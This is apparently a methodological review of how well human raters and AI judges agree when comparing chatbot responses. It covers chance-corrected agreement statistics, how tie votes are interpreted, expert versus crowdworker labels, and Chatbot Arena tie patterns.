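| Model | Rated "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 67% | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 60% | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
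| Pixtral Large | 45% | 46% | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.276 | 0.928 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 has the highest AC2 of the eight models and the second-lowest alpha. Pixtral 12B has the lowest AC2, but its alpha is more than twice Claude's. A reader who saw only one of these measures could be wrong about which model's responses were hardest to judge.

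The dominance of one rating doesn't fully explain the gap in alpha. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same share of "not at all harmful" ratings, yet alpha was 0.936 for GPT-4o and 0.360 for Claude. About half of GPT-4o's remaining ratings were "very" or "extremely" harmful, while 57 per cent of Claude's remaining ratings were "mildly harmful". Annotators could apparently separate GPT-4o's safe responses from its dangerous ones, and those large differences outweighed the annotators' small disagreements. Claude's responses differed less from one another, so a one-point disagreement lowered alpha more.

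Ford and colleagues give a similar explanation. Most of the disagreements they examined for the Claude models and GPT-5 were between neighbouring points on the scale, and very few were large. AC2 gives generous credit for such small disagreements. The ratings are therefore good evidence that Claude's responses were mostly harmless, but weak evidence about which were worse than others.

Frequent refusals to engage are unlikely to explain why agreement was lower for Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the later counts, annotators marked 63 per cent of GPT-4o's ratings as outright refusals and only 13 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.5's, yet GPT-4o had the highest alpha of any model. Van Doren and Ford (2025) had suggested the refusal explanation in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, an earlier paper on the first phase, which reported an overall alpha of about 0.80.

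### How the set of answers changes expected agreement

Adding a tie button lowers the agreement expected by chance. Raters who guessed evenly among the answers would agree, on average, half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. Raw agreement of 70 per cent therefore gives a chance-corrected score of 0.40 on a forced-choice form and 0.55 on a form with a tie button.

Raters rarely use all three answers (A, B and tie) equally. If A and B are equally common, the agreement expected by chance, which is used to calculate kappa, is 41.5 per cent when both raters vote for a tie 10 per cent of the time and 81.5 per cent when they do so 90 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore lower than the 50 per cent expected from a forced choice when raters seldom use the tie button, but much higher when they use it heavily.

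An option that nobody uses can also affect measured agreement. In the harmlessness example, neither rater voted for B. Removing B from the form would leave kappa at −0.05 but lower AC1 from 0.895 to 0.890, because Gwet's formula includes the number of possible answers. The effect is larger when votes are evenly divided. If both raters vote for a tie on 45 pairs and for A on another 45, AC1 is 0.87 with an unused B option and 0.80 without it. An unused option does not affect alpha, as Krippendorff shows by including an unused rank in one of his examples.

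Kappa can depend on how the researcher labels the answers. Suppose two raters each prefer the newer of two models in 80 per cent of pairs, never vote for a tie and agree on 80 per cent of pairs. If the researcher always labels the newer model A, expected agreement is 0.68 and kappa is about 0.38. If the researcher assigns the labels A and B at random for each pair, expected agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60. With random labels, kappa also counts the raters' agreement that the newer model is generally better. Either method is defensible, but a study should state which it used.

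### How precise the figures are

An agreement score comes from a sample of pairs, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For raw agreement between two raters, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

raw agreement ± 1.96 × √(raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / number of pairs)

In the harmlessness example, this gives an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. With 400 pairs and the same agreement, the interval would be half as wide. Gwet's formula for AC1 gives 0.83 to 0.96.

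The corresponding interval for kappa, −0.09 to −0.02, is too narrow. If both raters had voted for A on one of the 90 tied pairs, kappa would have been 0.11, well outside the interval. The formula can only use the variation in the sample, and this sample has no pair on which both raters saw a difference. In Gwet's simulations with 20 items and a dominant answer, the formula for kappa's variance gave about a fifth of the true value on average. With 100 items it was nearly right on average, but the estimate from a single sample can still be misleading.

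When more than two raters have judged each pair of responses, a computer can resample the pairs, allowing repeats, and recalculate the agreement score. Doing this a thousand times gives a range that contains 95 per cent of the results. Each sample should keep all the votes on a pair together, because they are related.

Such an interval shows how much the score might change with different responses, but not with different raters. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that earlier published variance formulas ignored the variation due to the choice of raters. Ford and colleagues give an interval of 0.956 to 0.967 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's AC2, which is narrow partly because each response in that phase had 12 ratings. But the same 12 annotators gave all the ratings, and a different 12 might have produced a score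 outside that range. A simple check is to remove one rater at a time and recalculate. If the score changes noticeably when a particular rater is left out, it partly reflects that person's habits.

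## How far raters have agreed and why they differ

Two people who compare the same pairs of chatbot responses usually agree on between 55 and 80 per cent of them. When they differ, one of them may have made a mistake, they may come from groups that judge differently, or they may want different things from a chatbot. An agreement score can't separate these causes, and it depends heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs and designed the rating form.

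### Published levels of agreement

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that the company's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63 per cent of roughly 320 pairs of responses. They called this agreement poor compared with similar projects, but suspected that the pairs were unrepresentative. Their preference model was also several percentage points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set, so the pairs may have been unusually hard.

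In OpenAI's figures from the same year, the screened raters who produced training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a second, unscreened group did so 77.3 per cent of the time. For the training data, raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, and Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, including the best against the worst, on which most people would agree. The researchers also asked raters to skip prompts with very unclear requests, which probably removed some disagreements.

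In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The form had a tie button, with instructions to use it sparingly.

| | Ties counted | Ties removed |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 63% | 81% |
| Follow-up question | 67% | 82% |
| Expected from random answers | 33% | 50% |

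The 63 per cent agreement rate comes from 721 comparisons between votes, and the 81 per cent rate from the 479 in which neither vote was a tie. If each comparison counts equally, two raters named the same winner about 54 per cent of the time and both called a tie 9 per cent of the time. One called a tie and the other named a winner in 24 per cent of comparisons, and they named opposite winners in 13 per cent. About two-thirds of the disagreements were therefore about whether one response was better.

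Four studies from 2026 cover a wider range of tasks. *AttuneBench* tests chatbots' emotional intelligence, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. Raters for *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* compared 400 pairs of responses in conversations about dementia care. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* used a comparison task whose answers, its researchers argue, are decidable rather than a matter of taste.

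| Task | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional intelligence | 57.6% | Cohen's kappa from −0.02 to 0.23 |
| Persuasiveness | 56.0% | Krippendorff's alpha 0.118 |
| Dementia care | Not given | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, Krippendorff's alpha 0.59 |
| Decidable answers | About 78% | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |

On the decidable task, three people gave each of 100 pairs one of four labels, including two kinds of tie. All three gave the same label on 70 pairs and three different labels on only five, which works out to 78 per cent agreement between any two raters on average. Agreement seems to be highest where a careful rater can work out the answer and lowest where the question is about feelings or persuasion. The type of question is a plausible explanation, but these studies also differ in almost everything else.

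### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The MT-Bench raters agreed with each other less often than OpenAI's raters when ties are counted (63 per cent) but more often when ties are removed (81 per cent). A study that removes ties, or never allows them, will usually report higher raw agreement.

The agreement rate also depends on whom each rater is compared with. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three people agree with the majority. On the first MT-Bench question, with ties counted, two people agreed 63 per cent of the time, while a person agreed with the majority 81 per cent of the time. Anthropic's 63 per cent compares workers with the researchers who employed them, and the two groups may have understood the task differently.

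Researchers can raise or lower agreement between raters by choosing different pairs of responses. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people judged 23 pairs, 21 of which the researchers had picked because AI models disagreed about them. Agreement on the overall preference ranged from 40 per cent on one pair to 100 per cent on others. Average agreement over such a set depends mostly on how many hard pairs it contains.

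Some agreement figures are correlations rather than shares of matching votes. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses with an intraclass correlation of 0.996. This version of the measure describes how reliable the average of all nine scores is, and averaging removes much of each person's error. Nine raters whose individual scores had a reliability of only 0.5 would still reach 0.90. The raters in this study did agree closely as individuals, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs.

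Two agreement figures for the same votes can differ because of how they are calculated. With 1,200 votes on dementia care, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha should be almost identical if both treat the answers as unordered. Alpha was higher, probably because it was calculated to count a tie vote and a vote for a winner as partial agreement. Agreement can be compared safely only between groups that judged the same pairs on the same form, using the same formula.

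### Mistakes and changes of mind

Suppose every pair has one better response, there is no tie button, and each rater independently picks the better response with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For two raters to agree 63 per cent of the time, each would have to be right on about 76 per cent of pairs. For 73 per cent agreement, each would have to be right on about 84 per cent. But agreement would also be 63 per cent if nobody made mistakes and 76 per cent of people preferred one response in each pair while 24 per cent preferred the other.

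Asking people to judge the same pair of responses twice helps to separate differences in taste from inconsistency, because a stable difference in taste can't explain why someone disagrees with their own earlier vote. People often change some of their answers the second time, so two people with identical tastes would still sometimes disagree.

Raters are also sometimes willing to change their votes when given a reason. When a rater's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, the form displayed GPT-4's explanation. Raters found the explanation reasonable in 75 per cent of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 per cent. Some had presumably missed a fault that the explanation pointed out, but others may have deferred to it because it sounded confident.

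In Anthropic's results, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained to predict the crowdworkers' votes. A model trained on many people's votes learns mainly what their judgments have in common, so it may avoid some of their individual mistakes. An earlier round of preference training may also have helped. The difference was small and the sample doubtful, so this is weak evidence.

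### Crowdworkers and experts

Groups of raters can differ in training, age or familiarity with chatbots. Finch and colleagues found that agreement between groups of students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers rarely exceeded an alpha of 0.5. In pairwise comparisons of overall quality, the developers also saw much larger differences between chatbots, with an average effect size of 0.69, compared with 0.14 for crowdworkers. But there were only three developers, so the effect of their expertise is hard to separate from that of their personal habits. The same problem affects *AttuneBench*, where the two raters who agreed least also differed most in background. One was a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and the other a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis.

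MultiPref offers a larger test, with two crowdworkers and two experts judging each of its 10,461 pairs of responses. Jha (2026) compared the two groups in *Whose Gold?*. The two experts differed on 50.1 per cent of pairs, and a group of two has no majority when its members differ, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts.

The groups' labels differed on 23.6 per cent of these pairs, or about 680. The groups named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of the pairs, or about 265. In the remaining disagreements, one group called a tie and the other named a winner. Jha regards the 9.2 per cent as a minimum, because pairs on which each group is unanimous are easier than average.

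These figures show how much a label can depend on who gave it, but they don't prove that expertise was the reason. Suppose 80 per cent of all people, expert or not, prefer response A to response B, and there are no ties. If you draw two pairs of raters at random and the members of each pair agree with each other, the two pairs will still choose opposite winners about 11 per cent of the time. A fairer test would regroup the four MultiPref raters into mixed pairs of one crowdworker and one expert, and check whether opposite verdicts become less common. Jha doesn't report that comparison.

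Despite these disagreements, crowdworkers and experts ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench, where the researchers and the people they recruited had judged some of the same pairs. The two groups gave different labels in 30.5 per cent of 246 comparable cases and chose opposite winners in 8.5 per cent, but the ranking did not change.

A ranking averages many votes, so a reversal that helps a model on one prompt can cancel a reversal that hurts it on another. The disagreements don't cancel out for anyone who uses the labels one at a time, for example to train a preference model or to test an AI judge. The AI judges Jha tested agreed slightly more with the crowdworkers.

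### Would a longer ranking survive?

Replacing the experts' labels with the crowdworkers' changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. Jha estimated that the difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. By that estimate, the closest two models, which were 0.8 points apart, had a 38 per cent chance of swapping, but they did not.

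Jha then imagined ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, with 2.2 points between neighbours. Each neighbouring pair would have a chance of about 19.5 per cent of swapping. If the nine pairs are independent, the chance that none of them swaps is

0.805⁹ ≈ 0.14,

so the chance of at least one swap is 0.86. With twenty models it is 0.9997.

The calculation assumes that the shifts follow a bell curve, are independent from model to model and would be as large for other models as for these six. It also assumes that the models are evenly spaced, but Jha points out that models on public leaderboards tend to bunch together, which would make a swap even more likely.

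Jha's check on the method is weaker than it looks. The calculation gives a 28 per cent chance of a change for six evenly spaced models, and resampling the real MultiPref data gave the same figure. But the gaps between the real models ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points, and the closest pair alone had a 38 per cent chance of swapping by the same method. The match is therefore probably a coincidence, and 0.86 is only a rough estimate. The general point still holds, because with more models in the same range, the gaps are smaller and a smaller shift is enough to reorder them.

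### What happens when a group is split

To use all 10,461 pairs, Jha needed a rule for groups whose two members disagreed. Each rule either ranks the three answers by priority or counts every disagreement as a tie.

| Rule for a split group | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B first, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
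| A first, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave out split groups (2,885 pairs) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

The rule in the top row, which Jha used for the main ranking, can overstate disagreement between experts and crowdworkers. If one expert votes for A, but the other expert and both crowdworkers vote for B, the experts' label becomes A. The pair then counts as a reversal, although three of the four raters preferred B.

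If every split vote counts as a tie, a reversal can occur only when both groups are unanimous. The 2.5 per cent in that row and the 9.2 per cent in the last row therefore come from the same 265 or so pairs, divided by different totals.

Only one rule changed the ranking, and Jha had included it as a hypothetical case. Jha attributes the change to B winning 1.78 times as often as A in the data. A rule that favours A overturns many votes for B, which would particularly hurt any models that appeared more often as B. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a rule that treats A and B alike and by collecting more than two votes from each group.

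### Differences of opinion and unclear requests

MultiPref's experts disagreed with one another on half the pairs, so differences between experts and crowdworkers can't be the main cause of disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out what raters disagreed about.

Researchers who studied the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets called a pair of responses divergent if raters disagreed about which was better, leaving out pairs where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. They found that 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were divergent. Under a stricter definition, in which each response had to be strongly preferred by at least one rater, the order reversed, with 11 per cent in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's raters had scored each response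 separately from one to five, and the researchers treated a gap of two or more points as a strong preference, so the comparison depends partly on that conversion.

The researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
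| The request has more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot can or can't do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
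| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The table makes that plausible, since matters of style appear far more often than errors.

However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses and did not ask the raters for their reasons. They also labelled only divergent pairs. Most pairs differ in length, including many on which all raters agree, so a difference in length does not show that length caused the disagreement. Labelling some unanimous pairs in the same way would show which features are more common when raters disagree. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for both datasets.

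Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the task. One prompt in HelpSteer2 tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Two raters with identical tastes could still disagree because they understood the request differently. The researchers found this problem in roughly a fifth of the pairs of responses on which raters diverged. The person who wrote the prompt could settle many of these cases, but someone else usually does the rating.

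Whether a disagreement comes from ambiguity or opinion also depends on the instructions. If the form tells raters to prefer the shorter of two adequate responses, many disagreements about length will disappear, even though the raters' own preferences haven't changed. That is an improvement if the researcher wants to apply a rule, but not if the aim is to learn what people like.

Preference models mostly fail to capture this kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary ones favoured one response in divergent pairs about as strongly as in pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual vote instead of just the majority label. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response. On MultiPref, it predicted votes as accurately as the ordinary model (66 per cent) and was better at spotting divergent pairs, though still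 far from reliable. It scored 0.615 at spotting them, compared with 0.458 for the ordinary model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why high agreement does not make ratings valid

Ratings are reliable if different raters give the same answers, and valid if the answers measure what the researcher meant to measure. For example, raters who always vote for the longer response will agree almost perfectly, but their votes measure length rather than helpfulness.

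Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested what happens when separate teams each work to raise agreement between their own members. Six teams of two researchers received the same short definitions of three qualities: how appropriate, informative and humanlike a chatbot's response was. Each researcher scored 50 responses from one to five. The two then compared scores in a recorded half-hour call, agreed on rules for difficult cases and tried again. They aimed for an average weighted kappa of 0.7.

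Only the two teams that scored the same responses again after each discussion reached the target. The other four scored new responses each time. The two successful teams may have agreed partly because they remembered what they had just discussed, and their agreement fell when they first moved to new responses.

Members of the two successful teams agreed less with the other team than with their own partner. The recordings show that this was because one team judged information by how specific a response was, while the other judged it by the response's length and correctness. Among the remaining teams, two gave a high humanlikeness score to a response that repeated a line from the conversation, because a person could have written the line. Two others gave it a low score because a person would not have repeated it. The paper compares these rules to common law, in which each country builds up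 its own precedents.

Next, Mechanical Turk workers used each team's written guidelines to score 400 responses. The table shows average agreement (kappa) for the four teams that had moved on to new responses each time.

| | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the same guidelines | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Workers with different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

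Guidelines made little difference to agreement on appropriateness, which people seem to understand in much the same way without help, but they mattered more for the other two qualities. Even with the same guidelines, the workers' agreement fell well short of 0.7, although Lee and colleagues had admitted only workers who reached that level with the researchers in a trial. For the two research teams that had reached 0.7 themselves, workers' agreement on information was only 0.09 and 0.20. Much of what those researchers had agreed on in their calls was evidently not passed on to the workers.

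The study used scores for single responses from older chatbots, and the researchers were also its authors, so the exact numbers may not carry over to pairwise votes, but the problem probably does. "Helpful" is at least as open to interpretation as "informative", and two companies could each train their raters to near-perfect agreement on different meanings of it. To check for this, a researcher can have a second team write guidelines from the same definition without seeing the first team's, then compare the votes of raters using each set.

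Ratings can be valid even when agreement is low. If half of all users like short answers and half like long ones, raters who split evenly have measured opinion correctly. Pushing them to agree would make the data look better but describe users less accurately.

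## What a tie vote means

A tie vote shows that a rater didn't pick a winner, but not why. The rater may think both responses are excellent or both useless, may be unable to choose, or may not have read them. These votes are all recorded the same way, even though they support different conclusions about the chatbots.

### Five reasons for the same vote

| Why the rater votes for a tie | Trace in the rest of the data | What would identify it |
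|---|---|---|
| Both responses are good | Ties gather on easy prompts, and most raters of the pair agree on the tie | Asking "Are both good, both bad, or in between?" |
| Both responses are bad | Ties gather on prompts that the models refuse or get wrong | The same question |
| The rater can't tell which is better | Other raters of the pair split between A, B and tie, and the same rater often answers differently the next time | Asking "Do you see no difference, or can't you tell?" |
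| Each response is better in a different way | The rater's answers on separate criteria point in opposite directions | Asking "Was each response better at something?" |
| The rater made no effort | Votes are fast, and one person's ties fall on all kinds of pairs | Including pairs with an obvious winner, since a careless rater may click through any follow-up question |

One would expect these traces when a tie has a single cause, but a real tie can have several at once. For example, a rater may half-read two long responses, find both acceptable and move on.

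Chatbot Arena has a separate button for "both are bad", so researchers can study those votes apart from ties. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* covers 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7 per cent were "tie" and 17.0 per cent "both are bad". Among votes on the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. The rise persisted when the researchers compared each voter's votes with that person's earlier ones and when they adjusted for the type of prompt. They concluded that people had become harder to please as better chatbots appeared. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4 to 20.6 per cent, because the models were improving too.

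The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. People who would once have voted for the less bad of two poor responses now rejected both. Because voters can press only one button, a "both are bad" vote can hide a preference. The specimen form avoids this by asking about quality only after a tie.

Conflicting criteria are easier to detect, provided that raters have answered a separate question on each one. Of the 4,847 MultiPref ratings that Pan and colleagues studied, 1,332 (27 per cent) were ties overall. By their figures, in roughly a tenth of these ties the rater judged one response better on at least one criterion and worse on none. These raters had noticed a difference but apparently thought it too small to matter. In the other ties, raters either found the responses equal on every criterion or preferred one response on some criteria and the other response on others. Only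 the separate answers distinguish these two cases.

Ties are also more common when two responses read alike. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 1.8 million Arena votes, counting both kinds of tie together. Voters called a tie 44 per cent of the time between versions of one model, 43 per cent between different sizes of one model, and 35 per cent between unrelated models. When voters picked a winner between related models, the results were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. For example, the larger Llama 3 model won 64.7 per cent of decisive votes against the smaller one, compared with the 60.3 per cent implied by their results against other models. Voters who saw no difference seem to have pressed a tie button instead of guessing, since guesses would have pulled the results towards 50 per cent.

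A tie vote cast without effort can be impossible to recognise on its own. Zhao, Rush and Goyal ran a voting script on Chatbot Arena, and any one of its tie votes would look the same as a careful voter's. Hired raters leave more evidence, because the researcher can see each rater's other votes and how long each one took.

The scoring method can also create ties that no judge intended. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave equal scores to some pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. When it compared the two responses directly, it named a winner 97.9 per cent of the time. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a judge would call a tie if asked to compare the responses.

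### Whether ties mean that two models are equal

Chess rating systems treat a draw as a sign that the players are equally strong, and public arenas have used similar systems for chatbots. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether ties between chatbots should be interpreted this way. They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on chatbots that search the web and 30,000 on models that also accept images. Ties made up roughly 30 to 40 per cent of each set.

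In the Elo system, model A's expected score against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

After each vote, A's rating changes by

K × (result − expected score),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and K controls how far one vote can move a rating. A model rated 200 points above its rival has an expected score of 0.76. If K is 10 and the voter calls a tie, the stronger model loses 2.6 points and the weaker one gains 2.6, so their ratings move closer together.

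Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a tie when the gap between the two models' expected scores was below a cut-off they had chosen using the first 5 per cent of the votes. Then they repeated this but left the ratings unchanged after every tie. They still predicted the ties, so they could not improve their accuracy simply by removing the difficult cases.

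| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2, another system designed for chess | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill, designed for online video games | 0.5% |

These gains are relative, and the absolute gains are small. On the image dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 42.8 to 45.1 per cent and TrueSkill's from 47.2 to 47.5 per cent. Accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random instead barely changed accuracy, so the gain did not come from using less data. Predictions of ties improved along with predictions of wins and losses.

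In the experiment, treating a tie as half a win made these ratings slightly worse. Ties may still contain information about the models that a system could use if it handled them differently.

To find out what ties depend on, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 votes on text chatbots, scoring each from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. These figures are risk ratios, so if voters normally called a tie 35 per cent of the time, a ratio of 1.37 would raise that to 48 per cent. This is intuitive, since almost any chatbot can name the capital of France, and there is only one right answer. Voters were also less likely to call a tie on the most subjective prompts, but the other ratings made no clear difference.

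Tang and colleagues then used all 106,000 votes to check whether models with similar ratings tied more often. They found almost no effect. Ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps between the two models' ratings, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96. They concluded that ties depend more on the prompt than on whether the models are equally good.

### How far that conclusion carries

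The difficulty labels are the weakest part of the evidence because an AI model supplied them and the researchers report no check against human labels. Random errors in the labels would usually weaken the measured link between easy prompts and ties, so the true link could be stronger. A bigger worry is that prompts labeled "very easy" may also be ones that nobody cared about. Someone who types "hi" to try out the site has little reason to compare the greetings carefully, so some ties on easy prompts may reflect a lack of effort rather than two equally good responses.

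The three datasets also seem to combine "tie" with "both are bad". In the larger set of Arena data, the two buttons together made up about 36 per cent of votes, which fits the 30 to 40 per cent that Tang and colleagues report, whereas plain ties made up only 19 per cent. Harder prompts should produce fewer pairs of good responses and more pairs of bad ones. These changes could cancel out, which might be why difficulty made no clear difference above the lowest rating. Counting the two buttons separately would test this.

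Other studies differ on how much the tie rate depends on whether the models are close in quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate on Arena and how far its win rate was from 50 per cent. The median tie rate was 11.4 per cent across all pairs and 21.1 per cent for closely matched pairs. The difference from Tang and colleagues' result may come partly from the unit of analysis. Averaging hundreds of votes on one pair of models evens out the differences between prompts, which makes the effect of closeness easier to see. But averaging can't explain why the tie rate nearly doubled in one study and hardly changed in the other. The studies probably also differ in which votes they counted as ties and which models they included.

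Similar wording may explain some of the link between close scores and ties, because models from the same family tend to have similar scores and also write alike. Bakshi and colleagues compared related and unrelated pairs of models whose scores were about equally close. Different sizes of one model tied more often than unrelated models at every level of closeness, and versions of one model did so at three levels out of four. Across all pairs of models, the correlation between similar wording and the tie rate was 0.36 to 0.43. A tie is therefore better evidence about the two responses than about the overall quality of the models that wrote them.

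It is a mistake to treat two models as equal because a study found no clear winner. If half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the overall result is even although no one voted for a tie. A study may also be too small to detect a real difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a rule of thumb that a researcher needs about 730 decisive votes for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 56 per cent.

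All these results come from volunteers, who usually know what they wanted because they wrote the prompt, and who can leave without voting. Hired raters judge responses to a stranger's prompt and must vote to get paid, which probably leads to more ties from uncertainty or lack of effort. But researchers who hire raters can choose the prompts. They could test whether the Arena pattern holds for hired raters by including easy and hard prompts in known proportions, with difficulty labeled by people who don't rate the responses.

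### A result that is almost all ties

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make chatbots more helpful on sensitive prompts without making them less safe. A model first rewrites the prompt to bring out a legitimate purpose the user might have, then uses the new prompt to rewrite its original response. For example, one model originally refused in a single line to explain how methamphetamine is made. Its new response still refused but added a lesson on forensic chemistry. The researchers later trained the models on the rewritten responses that turned out more helpful.

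An AI judge, Google's Gemma 4, compared the original and rewritten responses. It chose the more helpful one and the more harmful one, and could choose a tie on either question. The table shows results for four of the seven models, before the training step, on 3,267 English prompts from the LinguaSafe safety test.

| Model | Rewritten more helpful | Original more helpful | Tie on helpfulness | Rewritten less harmful | Original less harmful | Tie on harmlessness |
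|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.3% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8% | 33.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 37.3% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 96.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.0% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 0.5% | 8.9% | 90.6% |

Raters usually chose a winner on helpfulness but nearly always called a tie on harmlessness. Across all seven models and a second set of 939 prompts, the share of harmlessness ties ranged from 90.6 to 100 per cent. Manoranjan and colleagues concluded that the rewriting had neither made the responses less safe nor introduced new harm.

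The ties on their own support the claim that the rewritten responses were about as safe as the originals. They can't show that either set was safe, as this sum makes clear:

share unsafe after = share unsafe before + share made unsafe − share made safe

If the judge can reliably tell safe responses from unsafe ones, a high tie rate means that few pairs contain one safe response and one unsafe one. But the judge only compared the responses with each other, so its votes don't show what share was unsafe before the rewriting. A chatbot would have a tie rate of 100 per cent if it never gave dangerous instructions, or if it gave them on 30 per cent of prompts and gave equally dangerous ones after the rewriting.

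In the few decisive votes on LinguaSafe, across all seven models, the judge found the original response less harmful about 560 times and the rewritten response less harmful about 65 times. More than half of the 560 came from Mistral 7B, which often failed to follow the rewriting instructions. For most models, it is fair to say that the rewritten responses were no less safe than the originals, but Mistral 7B's are better described as slightly less safe. After the training step, most decisive votes favoured the new responses.

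### What people saw in the same comparisons

Manoranjan and colleagues checked the judge on 50 randomly chosen LinguaSafe prompts. For each pair of responses, they hired three Mechanical Turk workers who had at least 5,000 approved tasks and paid them $12 an hour. Workers chose A, B or a tie on each criterion without knowing which response was the original. On helpfulness, the workers' kappa was 0.48, and all three gave different answers on only one pair.

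The researchers give no kappa for harmlessness, though a note to their results implies it was 0.4 or lower. Kappa falls when one answer dominates, so a low value would not show that the workers judged badly.

The judge gave the same answer as most of the workers in 75.5 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 81.6 per cent of harmlessness comparisons. The harmlessness figure is consistent with agreement on 40 of 49 pairs. On the full set, the judge called at least 90 per cent of harmlessness comparisons ties, so it probably called nearly all of these pairs ties too. If it called all 49 ties, most of the workers named a less harmful response in the other nine pairs, or 18 per cent. With so few pairs, the true share could be from about 10 to 31 per cent. People may therefore have seen differences in harm considerably more often than the judge did. The claim that the rewriting did no harm depends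 partly on which response those workers preferred, which the researchers do not report.

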